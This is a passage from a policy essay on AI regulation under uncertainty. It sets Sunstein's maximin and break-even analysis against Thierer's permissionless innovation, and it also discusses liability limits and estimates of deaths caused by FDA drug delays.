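Sunstein discusses the problem of missing probabilities at length in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024). The title refers to the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty. Sunstein uses "Knightian uncertainty" to mean a situation in which the possible outcomes are known but no probabilities can be assigned to them. This differs from ignorance, in which people do not know what kinds of harm to expect.

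Uncertainty also comes in degrees. A regulator may know that the probability of a catastrophe is between 2 and 30 per cent but have no idea where in that range it falls. Sunstein calls this bounded uncertainty, and calls it pure uncertainty when there are no useful bounds. He gives several reasons why probabilities may be missing, for example that the event is new or unrepeatable, or that it depends on how the parts of a complicated system interact.

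Sunstein uses AI as one of his examples, asking whether the probability that it will produce "horrific harm within the next 50 years" is 10, 20, 40 or 60 per cent. Someone who derives probabilities from past frequencies cannot answer, and he doubts that anyone who treats them as degrees of belief has a sound basis for an answer either. He also warns against ignoring future changes whose character nobody yet knows, a habit that John Maynard Keynes described and, in Sunstein's reading, thought ridiculous. Sunstein's example of this habit is assuming that AI will be harmless because earlier inventions did no horrific harm.

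Many economists deny that this kind of uncertainty exists. Milton Friedman held that we can treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every conceivable event. Phillips-Robins agrees, and calls deep uncertainty (his term for uncertainty without numerical probabilities) "an incoherent concept in practical policymaking". A pedestrian reveals something about how likely she thinks an accident is, whether she crosses the road or waits. A government is in the same position, because doing nothing about a danger is also a choice. If it refuses to spend $1 billion to prevent a loss of $100 billion, it is acting as if the probability of the loss were below 1 per cent.

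He supports this with a Dutch book argument. Suppose someone assigns a probability of 60 per cent to rain tomorrow and also 60 per cent to no rain. They should be willing to pay $60 for a ticket worth $100 if it rains, and $60 for another worth $100 if it does not. They will then have spent $120 to receive $100, whatever the weather. Anyone who wants to avoid such losses has to keep track of their probabilities and make sure they add up. Critics reply that people can decline strange bets, and Phillips-Robins agrees but says that nobody can avoid making decisions.

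Sunstein grants that choices reveal probabilities of a sort, but he denies that this rules out real uncertainty. An observer could work out probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, and the dogs may still face real uncertainty. He also imagines an urn of 250 blue and green balls in unknown proportions. Someone who would win $1,000 for drawing a blue ball and lose $1,000 for a green one can decide whether to play, but the decision doesn't show how many balls are blue.

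The two positions are closer than they look. As Phillips-Robins says, a government that turns down the $1 billion precaution is acting as if the danger were below 1 per cent. But Sunstein's point is that this does not show that the danger *is* below 1 per cent. Phillips-Robins answers that officials should work on making better estimates, and Sunstein concedes that pure uncertainty is "pretty rare" and that most regulatory problems involve at worst a manageable range. They disagree about what to do when officials have improved their estimates as far as they can and the range is still very wide.

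### Break-even analysis

Regulators can respond to uncertainty by waiting until more is known. Until 2023, White House guidance to federal agencies, known as Circular A-4, suggested that they consider this when data were lacking. Sunstein points out that delay can lead to many deaths, as in a pandemic, and that without the missing information regulators usually cannot tell whether the delay is worthwhile.

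When the uncertainty is bounded, Sunstein recommends break-even analysis, in which a regulator checks whether a measure's benefits would exceed its cost across the whole range, or finds the point at which they would. Suppose that a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and has benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. The rule is worth having even at the bottom of the range, so the regulator does not need to know the probabilities. Or suppose that a new technology, such as some uses of AI, has costs of $500 million and benefits of between $600 million and $500 billion. Banning it would be a mistake, because even the lowest estimate of its benefits exceeds its costs.

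Both examples are easy because the whole range lies on one side of the break-even point. The method can also help when only the probability is in doubt. A $1 billion precaution that would certainly prevent a $100 billion loss breaks even if the probability of that loss is 1 per cent. If experts agree that the probability is between 2 and 30 per cent, the precaution is worth buying. If they can say only that it is between 0.1 and 5 per cent, the analysis shows that the decision depends on whether the probability is above 1 per cent, but does not settle it.

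The method fails under pure uncertainty, when the analyst cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes. Sunstein imagines a technology with costs of anywhere from zero to $900 billion, or far more if it might cause human extinction, and benefits of anywhere from zero to $900 billion, or perhaps $2 trillion. A ban might save the human race or destroy $2 trillion of benefits, so the analyst cannot say whether to worry more about wrongly banning the technology or wrongly allowing it.

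The Principle of Insufficient Reason, an old rule of thumb, would treat all the possibilities as equally likely. Sunstein rejects it as arbitrary because, by assumption, there is no more reason to think the possibilities equally likely than to think anything else. The result can also depend on how someone divides up the possibilities. Listing "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" gives catastrophe a one-in-two chance, while listing "catastrophe", "minor harm" and "no harm" gives it a one-in-three chance.

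### Maximin, Rawls and Gardiner

Maximin is the decision rule that picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It needs no probabilities, which makes it attractive when they are unknown. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrated it in 2006 with a choice between option A, which brings either $100 or being shot, and option B, which brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Maximin picks B because a slap on the wrist is much less bad than being shot.

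Most people would agree with maximin here, but that is partly because of how Gardiner set up the case. The political philosopher John Rawls had identified three conditions under which the rule is reasonable, and this case meets all of them:

1. The person choosing cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes, or can do so only with extreme uncertainty.
2. The person cares little, if at all, about gaining more than maximin guarantees.
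3. The other options have outcomes that the person could hardly accept.

Changing any of these facts weakens the case for B. Sunstein remarks that A might seem better if it were almost certain to bring $100 and B were almost certain to bring the slap. If the person needed exactly $100 for an urgent operation, the extra $50 would matter a great deal. If the worst outcome of A were two slaps on the wrist instead of a bullet, it would be reasonable to choose A.

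In his work on justice, Rawls imagined people choosing the basic rules of their society without knowing what place they would have in it. He argued that they should choose rules that made the worst position as good as possible. He called maximin a rule of thumb for special circumstances, not a good rule in general, and found it most convincing when all three conditions hold to the highest degree.

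Gardiner turned these conditions into the Rawlsian Core Precautionary Principle, under which people should take precautions against the worst outcome when all three conditions hold. He added that the outcomes must be "realistic", so that only credible threats count. Otherwise, anyone could block any action by inventing a disaster it might cause.

He thought climate change was a good case for the principle because the climate system is too complex for reliable probabilities, the damage might be catastrophic, and the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. Sunstein rejects the last claim. He says that countries following maximin would immediately spend a great deal on cutting emissions, which would make energy much more expensive and probably increase unemployment and poverty. People cannot be expected to care little about these losses.

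Gardiner also applied his principle to genetically modified crops, and the philosopher Jon Elster had used maximin in 1983 to argue against nuclear power. Sunstein thinks both examples now look badly out of date. Elster had dismissed solar, wind and water power as mere "interesting side options", and Sunstein asks what unstated judgement of probability lay behind that remark. An argument meant to avoid probabilities can still rely on a guess about which alternatives will succeed.

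### Objections to maximin

Phillips-Robins argues that Gardiner's demand for realistic threats reintroduces probabilities. A regulator might tolerate a 0.01 per cent chance of an accident at a nuclear plant but not a 0.001 per cent chance that a new pathogen will escape from a laboratory. To set the right threshold for each danger, the regulator needs numerical probabilities, and could then use them in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Sunstein also notes in a footnote that anyone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic has assigned it some kind of probability. But a rough judgement may be enough to tell whether a threat meets the threshold. An engineer can say that a failure is more than a remote possibility without knowing whether its probability is 2 per cent or 20, whereas a cost-benefit analysis might give opposite answers at those two figures.

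Economists have also complained that maximin makes sense only for someone infinitely averse to risk. In Phillips-Robins's example, a new heart drug would probably save thousands of lives, but experts see a 0.001 per cent chance that the trials missed a serious long-term danger to millions of people. Under maximin, the regulator must reject the drug, which is absurd. The example does not count against Gardiner, because the experts have supplied a probability and so Rawls's first condition fails. Sunstein answers the economists in the same way. He accepts that their complaint is strong when the uncertainty is bounded and every probability in the range is small, such as when the probability of a terrible outcome is between 0.02 and 0.05 per cent.

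Phillips-Robins raises a further objection that is harder to answer. Vaccines, surveillance and laboratory rules all make the worst possible pandemic less likely, but no policy rules it out. The worst outcome is therefore the same under every policy, and maximin, which compares options only by their worst outcomes, cannot rank them. Ranking them requires a judgement about how far each policy lowers the probability of such a pandemic.

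Sunstein is more concerned about what people can give up by following maximin. He thinks serious problems arise if removing the worst case imposes high costs and risks, eliminates large benefits or "miracles", or creates new dangers of unknown probability.

Sunstein illustrates the costs of maximin with an imagined society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability and many lesser hazards, some of them extremely bad and up to 90 per cent likely. It can remove any hazard for a high price. Under maximin, the society would spend its money on the possible catastrophes first, and after paying to remove even one, it may have nothing left for the harms that are almost certain. Following the rule could leave it in poverty.

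Sunstein writes that eliminating AI's worst-case scenarios would also mean losing "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more". In his simpler numerical example, allowing a new technology rather than banning it might bring net benefits of $2 billion a year at best and a net loss of $10 million a year at worst. Under maximin, the country should ban the technology, because a loss of $10 million is worse than no loss. If the country would hardly notice $10 million, that is a foolish reason to give up the chance of $2 billion. Sunstein suggests that in some such cases people should follow the opposite rule, maximax, and pick the option with the best possible outcome.

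Maximin favours a precaution only when the precaution's worst outcome is better than the worst outcome of going without it. A precaution may create new dangers of unknown probability, and if one of them could be catastrophic, the comparison has to include it. Maximin then no longer clearly favours the precaution, and if the two catastrophes are equally bad, it favours neither option. This difficulty underlies Sunstein's paralysis argument.

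### Where Sunstein comes down

Rawls's second condition protects maximin from most of these objections, since a person who cares little about further gain loses little by following the rule. But it also makes the rule almost trivial. Everyone would pay $1 to remove a possible catastrophe, and policy disputes arise because the price is higher. Sunstein therefore treats the condition as a matter of degree. He thinks regulators should ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much they would lose by guarding against it.

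They can often answer both questions without any probabilities. Suppose that one option has a best outcome of 10 and a worst of −5, and another has a best of 15 and a worst of −6. Maximin picks the first. There is little reason to follow it if the step from −5 to −6 is a minor inconvenience and the step from 10 to 15 is a large improvement, but much more reason if the step from −5 to −6 is a matter of life and death. Sunstein calls this comparison a crude form of cost-benefit analysis. It requires at least a rough idea of how much worse one outcome is than another. He admits that a government may lack this when, for example, it compares the deaths from a pandemic with the cost of an enormous effort to control it.

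Sunstein finds some indirect support for his approach in research by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, who asked people how a society should distribute goods. Most preferred the highest average on condition that nobody fell below a decent minimum. They chose this over the highest average alone and over making the worst-off person as well off as possible regardless of the effect on everyone else. Sunstein thinks a sensible society would treat precautions similarly, guarding against especially bad outcomes without basing every decision on them.

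Sunstein concludes that maximin makes most sense when one option has a much worse worst case than the other, the possible gains are not hugely different, and following the rule does not involve extremely large losses. He offers no rule for harder cases and believes that decision theory cannot supply one. Early in the essay, he describes its final paragraphs as a "(mildly desperate) request for help".

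Those final paragraphs nevertheless conclude in favor of precaution. Sunstein writes that where a genuine catastrophe has an unknown probability and it would be imprudent to "wait and learn", "it is reasonable to take strong protective measures", and he names AI as one such problem. He adds that the measures will help people sleep better at night, and if they turn out to have been excessive, "well, so be it". He is referring to a delay in regulation, which lets people use a model sooner, whereas the developer in the worked example above delayed the model's release.

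Sunstein concedes a good deal more here than critics of precaution usually do, but he does not endorse a proof-of-safety rule. He says only that strong measures are reasonable, which leaves room for other reasonable choices, and he does not specify the measures or who should bear the burden of proof. His conclusion is also hard to reconcile with his warning about the extraordinary gains from AI, unless the measures reduce the danger without giving up most of those gains.

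His publications on AI in the following year were about how far people should rely on it. The book chapter *Artificial Intelligence* (Sunstein, 2025) discusses "Choice Engines", AI systems that would help consumers make better decisions. His book *Imperfect Oracle* is about when to trust an algorithm over one's own judgement. In a podcast interview about the book, Scaling Laws' *Cass Sunstein on What AI Can and Cannot Do* (2025), he discusses why AI cannot predict revolutions or cultural hits.

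## Thierer's case for permissionless innovation

Sunstein considers strong protective measures reasonable when the probability of a catastrophe is unknown. Adam Thierer would ask for more evidence before the government intervenes. In *Permissionless Innovation*, first published in 2014, Thierer (2016) describes the central dispute in technology policy as the "permission question" of whether inventors must get approval from officials before they develop and release something new. He thinks they generally should not have to, unless someone makes a compelling case that the invention will seriously harm society.

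Thierer argues that people learn what is safe and useful by trial and error, and that governments that plan for hypothetical worst cases give up the best ones. He concludes that the law should allow innovation by default and put the burden of proof on whoever wants a restriction. He also believes that existing law and voluntary standards can handle most harms as they appear. A reader can accept some of these claims and reject others, for example by agreeing about trial and error but doubting that a court could compensate the victims of a catastrophe.

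### Wildavsky on trial and error

Thierer takes his account of learning from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who wanted to replace the precautionary principle with a principle of resilience. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), Wildavsky argued that taking risks makes life safer over time. He opposed "trial without error", his term for the demand that nobody try anything until they know it will not go wrong. Nobody can know that about anything new, so the demand would stop all new activity, including activity that would reduce existing dangers.

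He had used the phrase nine years earlier in *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter to *American Scientist* about the accident at Three Mile Island. He wrote that the first version of a machine is rarely reliable and that people correct its faults as they gain experience with it. Without a first version, they can't learn how to build a better one. He thought the steam engine would never have passed such a test. Proving that no harm will occur is also extremely expensive, because the developer has to rule out one hypothetical danger after another.

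Wildavsky contrasted two strategies for dealing with danger. Anticipation means predicting harms and preventing them, usually through central regulation. Resilience means being able to recover from harms after they occur, including harms nobody predicted. In energy policy, for example, he recommended using several sources of power so that the country could cope if one failed. He thought too much anticipation weakens resilience because it uses up resources people will need when something unexpected happens.

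Short (1990), reviewing Wildavsky's 1988 book in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, explained that Wildavsky favoured anticipation when people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it. If only one of these is true, Wildavsky leaned towards resilience, because a preventive measure might do more harm than good. On this test, resilience looks like the better strategy for frontier AI, since experts disagree about how likely the dangers are and how to prevent them.

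But Wildavsky also described conditions that frontier AI may not meet. He wanted people to "sample the unknown in small doses", and he relied on backup systems that do not all fail together. Millions of people may use the same frontier model, so a single fault can affect them all at once. In the 1979 letter, he still supported guarding against the "most likely or most dangerous" evils. In *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978), he and Sanford Weiner wrote that if the slightest error could cause a catastrophe, people would need to anticipate "difficulties from which we could not recover". If frontier AI is both poorly understood and capable of irrecoverable harm, Wildavsky's writings contain an argument for each strategy.

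Short also questions Wildavsky's evidence. Wildavsky observed that society had become safer while new hazards kept appearing, and inferred that the safety benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers. Short replies that scientists discovered many of these "new" hazards by monitoring public health more closely, which required governments to take an active, anticipatory role. The improvement in safety is therefore partly evidence for anticipation. He adds that trial and error makes people safer only if companies' short-term interests are compatible with learning from their mistakes, an assumption he says research has often failed to support.

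### The cost of planning for worst cases

Thierer argues that if governments base policy on worst-case scenarios, the best-case scenarios will never happen. One of his examples is 23andMe, a genetic testing company that the FDA ordered in 2013 to stop marketing health information with its $99 home kit. When the company later returned to the market, the FDA at first let customers see only limited results.

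In an article for Communications of the ACM, Thierer and a colleague support the larger case for permissionless innovation with estimates of the deaths that delaying driverless cars could cause. About 40,000 people died on American roads in 2016, and they claim that driverless cars could reduce such deaths by up to 90 per cent. They cite a model in which a 5 per cent regulatory delay leads to 15,500 additional deaths, and a 25 per cent delay to 112,400. These figures assume that the cars are much safer than human drivers. If a particular car were more dangerous, delaying it would save lives. The estimates show how many lives could be lost if regulators wrongly held back a safer car, but not how often regulators would make that mistake.

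Thierer also thinks that people tend to exaggerate the dangers of new technology. Like Sunstein, he mentions loss aversion and the ease with which people remember dramatic events. He adds nostalgia, news organisations that profit from alarm, and established companies that exploit fear of their new competitors. He calls an intense public reaction to a new technology a "technopanic", and *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) applies the term to warnings about AI in 2023 and 2024. These influences may explain why some fears spread, but whether a particular fear is mistaken depends on evidence about the technology.

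### Innocent until proven guilty

Thierer wants the advocates of a restriction to show, through a rigorous benefit-cost analysis, why people should not be free to experiment. Placing the burden of proof on them would matter most when nobody has good evidence about a technology, because the side with the burden then loses. He says that this position is not absolutist and that some precautionary rules may pass a benefit-cost test.

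A paper from the R Street Institute, the think tank where Thierer works, compares the two defaults to criminal law. It argues that the precautionary principle treats an algorithm as guilty until proven innocent, a standard people generally reject as unfair to individuals. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because courts presume innocence to avoid punishing people who have done nothing wrong, and requiring a licence doesn't judge anyone's conduct. Surgeons and airline pilots need a licence before they can work, and few people would say this treats them as criminals.

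Trial and error justifies permissionless innovation as the default only if new technologies are usually beneficial and people can usually correct the mistakes they make with them. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), an essay on the blog Technology Liberation Front, Thierer quotes two analysts who believe that the vast majority of innovations are beneficial and pose little risk. This is a good reason not to require approval for every new app, but it is less relevant to a proof-of-safety rule for a few of the most capable models, which may be much riskier than the average innovation.

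### Courts, recalls and soft law

Thierer supports some regulation of AI, but he thinks that ex post remedies are generally better than prior restraints and that American law already provides many such remedies. People harmed by an AI system can sue for negligence, a defective product or breach of contract, and can combine their claims in a class action. Many agencies can order recalls, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair and deceptive practices.

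He would supplement these remedies with soft law, meaning informal rules, norms and agreements without legal force, such as professional codes of ethics and industry best practices. He approves of a framework for managing AI risks that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, published in draft in 2022. It was meant to help organisations respond to new risks as they emerged, rather than to list every known risk in advance.

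He prefers these methods mainly because legislators cannot predict how AI will fail. A precautionary rule may prohibit harmless things and miss harms that nobody foresaw. Once a rule exists, it also tends to stay unchanged. He cites a 2017 survey by the consultancy Deloitte, which found that the US government had never updated 68 per cent of federal regulations and had updated another 17 per cent only once. Some of those rules may still work well, so the survey does not show how many are obsolete. But a test written for one year's models could easily be useless for the next year's.

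Because soft law is easier to change, it is also easier to abandon. A company might follow a voluntary testing standard until a competitor gained an advantage by ignoring it. Thierer replies, mainly in discussing international agreements, that soft law may be the only option available even where more precaution might be justified.

### The exception for catastrophic harm

Thierer accepts that for some technologies the possible harm is so great that people cannot be left to experiment. In the book, he gives uranium and bazookas as obvious examples of things that governments restrict. He would apply at least a light version of the precautionary principle where an innovation threatens "tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic harm". A table in the same chapter adds that precaution might make sense when the harm is highly probable and generally does not when it is highly improbable. (He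 also wants more caution about human cloning and genetic experimentation, because they raise questions about what it means to be human.)

The scope of this exception depends on whether a harm must meet all the conditions or only one. In the 2022 essay, Thierer reserves the most extreme controls for harms that are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb". In the R Street Institute's March 2025 *Weekend Interview*, he lists the first five conditions again but joins them with "and" instead of "or". The exception is very wide if one condition is enough, since a car with faulty brakes directly threatens life and limb, but it covers very few technologies if a harm must meet all five.

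Thierer's own examples do not fit the strict version of his test, which requires harm to be highly probable. Any one sale of a bazooka, for example, would probably not lead to a killing. In the 2022 essay, he says that "killer robots", meaning autonomous weapons, already satisfy the test, but he does not estimate how likely they are to cause a catastrophe. He seems willing to relax the probability requirement when the harm is bad enough and the technology has few peaceful uses.

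Frontier AI is a harder case because the same model may be useful to millions of people and dangerous in the hands of a few. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a pandemic caused by that weapon would be tangible, irreversible and catastrophic. People disagree about whether the threat is also immediate and highly probable. The strict version of the exception requires both, so a 5 per cent chance of a pandemic would not qualify.

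Yet the benefit-cost analysis that Thierer recommends could support a precaution against that same 5 per cent chance if the damage would be large enough compared with the cost of preventing it. A strict requirement of high probability would therefore rule out some precautions that pass his benefit-cost test. He could avoid the conflict by dropping the requirement and relying on the analysis instead. But where nobody can estimate the probability, the analysis may be inconclusive, and his burden of proof then favours releasing the model.

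### Thierer on existential risk

Thierer (2023) gives the fullest account of his views on AI catastrophe in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, an R Street study published that June. Three months earlier, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute had called on AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model. Thierer asks whether global controls on AI could work, and whether they might create bigger existential risks than those they were meant to prevent.

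Thierer also considers a proposal by legal scholars to make algorithmic systems unlawful by default. Before deploying a system, developers would have to show that it was not harmful and then either certify it themselves or seek approval. Thierer objects that this would greatly limit innovation in AI and robotics. He expects it to lead to fewer products, higher prices, slower growth and fewer jobs, and to prevent developers from learning by experiment.

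The most direct challenge to Thierer's view of learning comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argues that people cannot deal with existential risks by trial and error, because nobody would survive the error to learn from it. Thierer answers that even if permissionless innovation is the wrong default for such risks, the precautionary principle is not automatically the right one. He cites Bostrom's own observation that stopping technological development would require ending inventive activity almost everywhere in the world. Thierer thinks this is unrealistic and would itself be an existential catastrophe.

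This answer is effective against a ban on all new technology, but Bostrom proposed something much narrower. He wanted governments to slow the most dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect against them. Thierer reports the proposal fairly, including Bostrom's admission that it would be hard to carry out. Thierer's case against it is mostly about enforcement.

A government that wanted to limit AI would probably have to control "compute", the computing power that developers use to train and run models. Thierer argues that this is much harder than controlling nuclear weapons, because uranium and centrifuges are hard to obtain and have few uses, while data and computing power are easy to obtain and have countless legitimate uses. He adds, citing a 2016 article, that people can do AI research at home on ordinary hardware. But he also describes compute as the "enormous computing capabilities"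 behind powerful systems. A rule limited to frontier models would need to track only the largest collections of chips, though it might become harder to enforce as developers learned to do more with less hardware.

His other main objection is international competition. He expects many countries to refuse a pause while their adversaries develop the same technology. He supports treaties against some malicious uses, as well as constant communication between governments, companies and researchers. In *Existential Risks & Global Governance Issues around AI & Robotics*, a draft of the same material for a book, he accepts that countries may sometimes have to act alone or in pairs when a threat to national security is clear and immediate, but he warns that this has risks, including war.

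In a September 2023 article for the Technology Liberation Front, Thierer accused some commentators and policymakers of exchanging a hypothetical risk from powerful AI for a "very real existential risk", authoritarian control over computing and science. Some proposals gave him grounds for concern. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, had argued that governments should be willing to enforce a shutdown of advanced AI with airstrikes on data centres. But requiring a domestic licence for a few models would fall far short of authoritarian control of science. To show that licensing would lead to such control, Thierer would need evidence that this outcome is likely, as he also asks of people who fear AI.

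Thierer has continued to oppose new AI rules. His publication list on the blog includes testimony against a Connecticut bill and a letter asking Virginia's governor to reject another, both from February 2025. In the interview the following month, he called attempts to limit computing power a "war on computation" and said that 820 AI bills were pending in the United States. He disputed the assumption that a more powerful system is necessarily more dangerous, and compared AI's treatment to that of nuclear power, which he believes precautionary regulation has all but eliminated. He has also attacked the idea of an "FDA for algorithms" and SB 1047, a California bill on frontier model safety.

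### Does the history of the internet carry over?

Thierer's favourite evidence for permissionless innovation is the internet. In the 1990s, the US government let companies build online businesses without prior approval, and American companies came to lead the industry. He and his co-author say European countries took a more precautionary approach and lost talent as a result. He admits that the digital revolution "has not been all sunshine and roses", but thinks people adapted to it and are much better off.

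Most failures of the early internet were small enough for people to learn from them and recover. If an online shop collapsed or a website gave bad advice, some people lost money, others learned from the mistake, and the rest of the network kept running. People could also learn from a pandemic that a frontier model helped someone start, but the harm would be far greater. The success of the internet shows that societies can recover from many moderate failures, but it is little evidence of whether they could recover from a very large one.

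Thierer's examples of worthwhile risk have a related weakness. In the 2022 essay, he praises ship captains who leave port and Wilbur Wright, who remarked that anyone looking for perfect safety should sit on a fence and watch the birds. Wright mainly risked his own life, whereas an AI failure could harm people who never used the model or agreed to the risk. Short makes the same complaint about Wildavsky, who focused on total benefits and harms and said little about who would bear them.

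Thierer can reply that his exception covers catastrophes and that most AI systems will fail in more ordinary ways. This is probably true of programs that sort photographs or recommend films, and the history of the internet is a reasonable guide for such products. For the few models that might cause a disaster, the reply leaves open how much evidence the exception requires.

Thierer also argues, more practically, that learning by doing can begin before a full release. The 2022 essay quotes the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who recommends testing technologies in laboratories, prototypes and pilot programmes, then monitoring and changing them in use. A careful developer could follow this advice with a frontier model and learn a great deal while the possible damage was still small. Many supporters of regulation also want this early testing, but they disagree with Thierer about whether the law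 should require it.

### When the damage exceeds the firm's assets

Liability can replace prior approval only if the threat of having to pay makes companies careful. The threat works badly when a company could do more damage than it can pay for, which economists call the judgment-proof problem.

Suppose a developer with $20 billion in assets is about to release a model that has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the developer can lose at most $20 billion, so its own expected loss is only $200 million. A $1 billion safeguard that removed the danger would be well worth its price to society, but the developer would need to have $100 billion at stake to break even on it.

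Insurance could encourage developers to adopt the safeguard, because an insurer that might have to pay out $100 billion would charge a higher premium for a model without it. Thierer and his co-author recommend waiting for insurance markets to develop. But a developer with limited assets has little reason to buy that much cover voluntarily, because the policy would mostly protect other people. The government could make insurance compulsory, but that would be an ex ante rule, and an insurer that refused to cover a model would in effect block its release.

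Even a company that could pay may escape liability. Victims have to find out what harmed them and prove that the company was legally responsible, which is difficult when the harm appears years later or a criminal has misused the model. Short cites research showing that American tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, had failed to deter companies from causing injuries that stayed hidden for a long time. A court also cannot order a developer to recover copies of a model whose weights are already public, and nobody could sue after a catastrophe that killed everyone.

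Lawmakers could respond by making liability stricter, but Wildavsky would have objected. He valued the older tort law because it required proof of fault and fitted the remedy to the harm in each case. He thought strict liability, under which a company pays even if it was not careless, had made the law too much like regulation. Cities and companies spent heavily on insurance and kept useful products off the market, and he believed the public gained very little safety in return. If he was right, a liability rule strong enough to deter a catastrophe would have some of the drawbacks of the approval system it was meant to replace.

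Thierer and his co-author also want the government to keep and expand the legal immunities that protect intermediaries when others misuse their services. They leave open how far the makers of driverless-car software should be liable. A similar immunity for frontier developers would remove much of their liability for misuse, including the misuse that people fear most. Liability can substitute for prior approval only if it still applies in those cases.

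Liability remains useful for smaller and more common harms. If an AI system gives a customer bad financial advice or a hospital a wrong diagnosis, the victim can usually be identified and the company can usually afford to pay. Courts can then respond after the harm occurs, so nobody has to predict it. Governments could rely on liability for these harms and still require approval for models that might cause a disaster.

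### The rules between the two poles

A table in Thierer's book contrasts the two visions of policy. It associates the precautionary principle with fear of risk, centralised control and "Better safe than sorry", and permissionless innovation with experimentation, decentralised control and "Nothing ventured, nothing gained". In a 2021 white paper, Gilad Rosner of the IoT Privacy Forum and Vian Bakir of Bangor University argued that contrasts like this present a false choice between innovation and regulation. Emotional AI Lab's *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*, a summary of their work, describes how critics caricature precaution as hostility to technology.

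Rosner and Bakir's main counterexample is the European Union's draft law on AI. The draft would have banned a few uses, such as systems that manipulate people subliminally in harmful ways. For systems that were not high-risk, it relied on voluntary codes of conduct. It also required some products, including those that detect emotions, to be transparent about what they were doing. Rosner and Bakir point out that supporters of permissionless innovation recommend both voluntary codes and transparency. One law could therefore apply precaution to some systems and lighter rules to others.

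Thierer can fairly answer that he never denied this. In the 2022 essay, he says there are many hybrid approaches and the important question is which pole the initial default is closer to. His own exception is a hybrid too, since it combines general freedom with restrictions on a few dangerous technologies.

But Thierer sometimes overlooks the intermediate rules. In the same essay, he concludes that almost all versions of the precautionary principle treat innovation as guilty until proven innocent, although mild versions such as the Rio Declaration's leave the burden of proof open. His objection to making people wait for permission therefore applies to strong precaution, but not to a law that requires developers to publish their test results or report accidents. He could still object that such a law was expensive or would soon be out of date.

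Other rules are harder to classify. A law modeled on the rule for human drug trials might let a developer release a frontier model 30 days after sending its test results to a regulator, unless the regulator found a serious danger. The developer would not need anyone's approval, and the regulator would have to justify stopping the release, as Thierer thinks it should. But the law would still be an ex ante rule, and it would delay each release by up to a month. Thierer's benefit-cost test would allow it if its supporters could show that testing the models was likely to prevent more harm than the delay would cause.

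## The costs of holding back a safe model

When a regulator delays a safe model by a month, the loss depends on what people could have done with it in that time. Critics of drug regulation have long made this point. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deadly Overcaution* asks: if a newly approved drug will start saving lives tomorrow, how many people died yesterday waiting for the FDA to act?

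A 2026 essay, *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, applies the argument to frontier models. It followed a remark by Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, that the government might allow the release of advanced models only once they were "proven safe". The essay takes up the case that Thierer and Neil Chilson made against an "FDA for algorithms" in a 2023 paper. Its main example is beta-blockers, a class of heart drugs.

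### The beta-blocker delay

According to the essay, the FDA first approved the beta-blocker propranolol in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The essay says experts estimate that this and related delays led to thousands of deaths a year. These estimates come from research in the 1970s and 1980s. *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), which tells the story in similar words, cites a 1978 estimate by William Wardell that beta-blockers could save 10,000 American lives a year, but his figure was for practolol, a different drug from propranolol.

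Practolol turned out to have serious side effects. *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* (Gieringer, 1985) lists it among major drug accidents, with about 1,000 claims from British patients. Doctors discovered the problem only after patients had taken the drug for a combined 250,000 years. If Wardell's estimate was right, practolol would still have saved many more people than it injured, but an estimate of the harm from the delay should subtract the injuries the drug would have caused.

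Gieringer's own example is a third beta-blocker, timolol. In November 1981 the FDA approved it for preventing second heart attacks, seven months after researchers had published a study suggesting it could save 6,500 to 10,000 American lives a year. He calculates that 4,000 to 5,800 people died because of those seven months of delay. Wardell had pointed to evidence from as early as 1974 that beta-blockers prevented second heart attacks. If the delay began then, Gieringer estimates that it led to 45,000 to 70,000 deaths.

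The larger estimate assumes that the FDA should have acted on the weaker evidence of 1974, which would have meant lowering its standard of proof. The smaller estimate assumes only that the agency should have read a finished study faster. A lower standard would also have let through more drugs that did not work, and the larger estimate leaves out the harm they would have done.

Both estimates also assume that doctors would have prescribed timolol widely as soon as they could. Gieringer notes that they could already prescribe propranolol to prevent second heart attacks, but were usually reluctant to use a drug for a purpose the FDA had not approved. Even with FDA approval, many suitable patients were still not getting beta-blockers nineteen years after the timolol decision. UCSF's *Wider Use of Beta-Blockers After Heart Attacks Could Save Thousands of Lives* (2000) reports a study of what would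 happen if doctors gave the drugs to all suitable survivors, about 400,000 people a year.

### Counting lives on both sides

Gieringer also estimated how many lives are lost to delays in new drugs generally. He asked medical experts how much of the fall in American death rates between 1950 and 1977 was due to new drugs, and arrived at 50 to 102 fewer deaths a year per 100,000 people. New drugs therefore lowered the death rate by about two to four per 100,000 each year. If every new drug had arrived a year later, this improvement would always have been a year behind, and 37,000 to 76,000 more people would have died each decade. After adjusting for approval times of 8 to 19 months, and leaving out tuberculosis drugs at the low end, he estimated that 21,000 to 120,000 lives were lost to delay each decade.

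To estimate the benefits of FDA review, he compared drug accidents in the United States with those in other developed countries. He concluded that the stricter American system prevented about 5,000 deaths and injuries a decade, or 10,000 at most. By his figures, the delays killed more people than the reviews saved.

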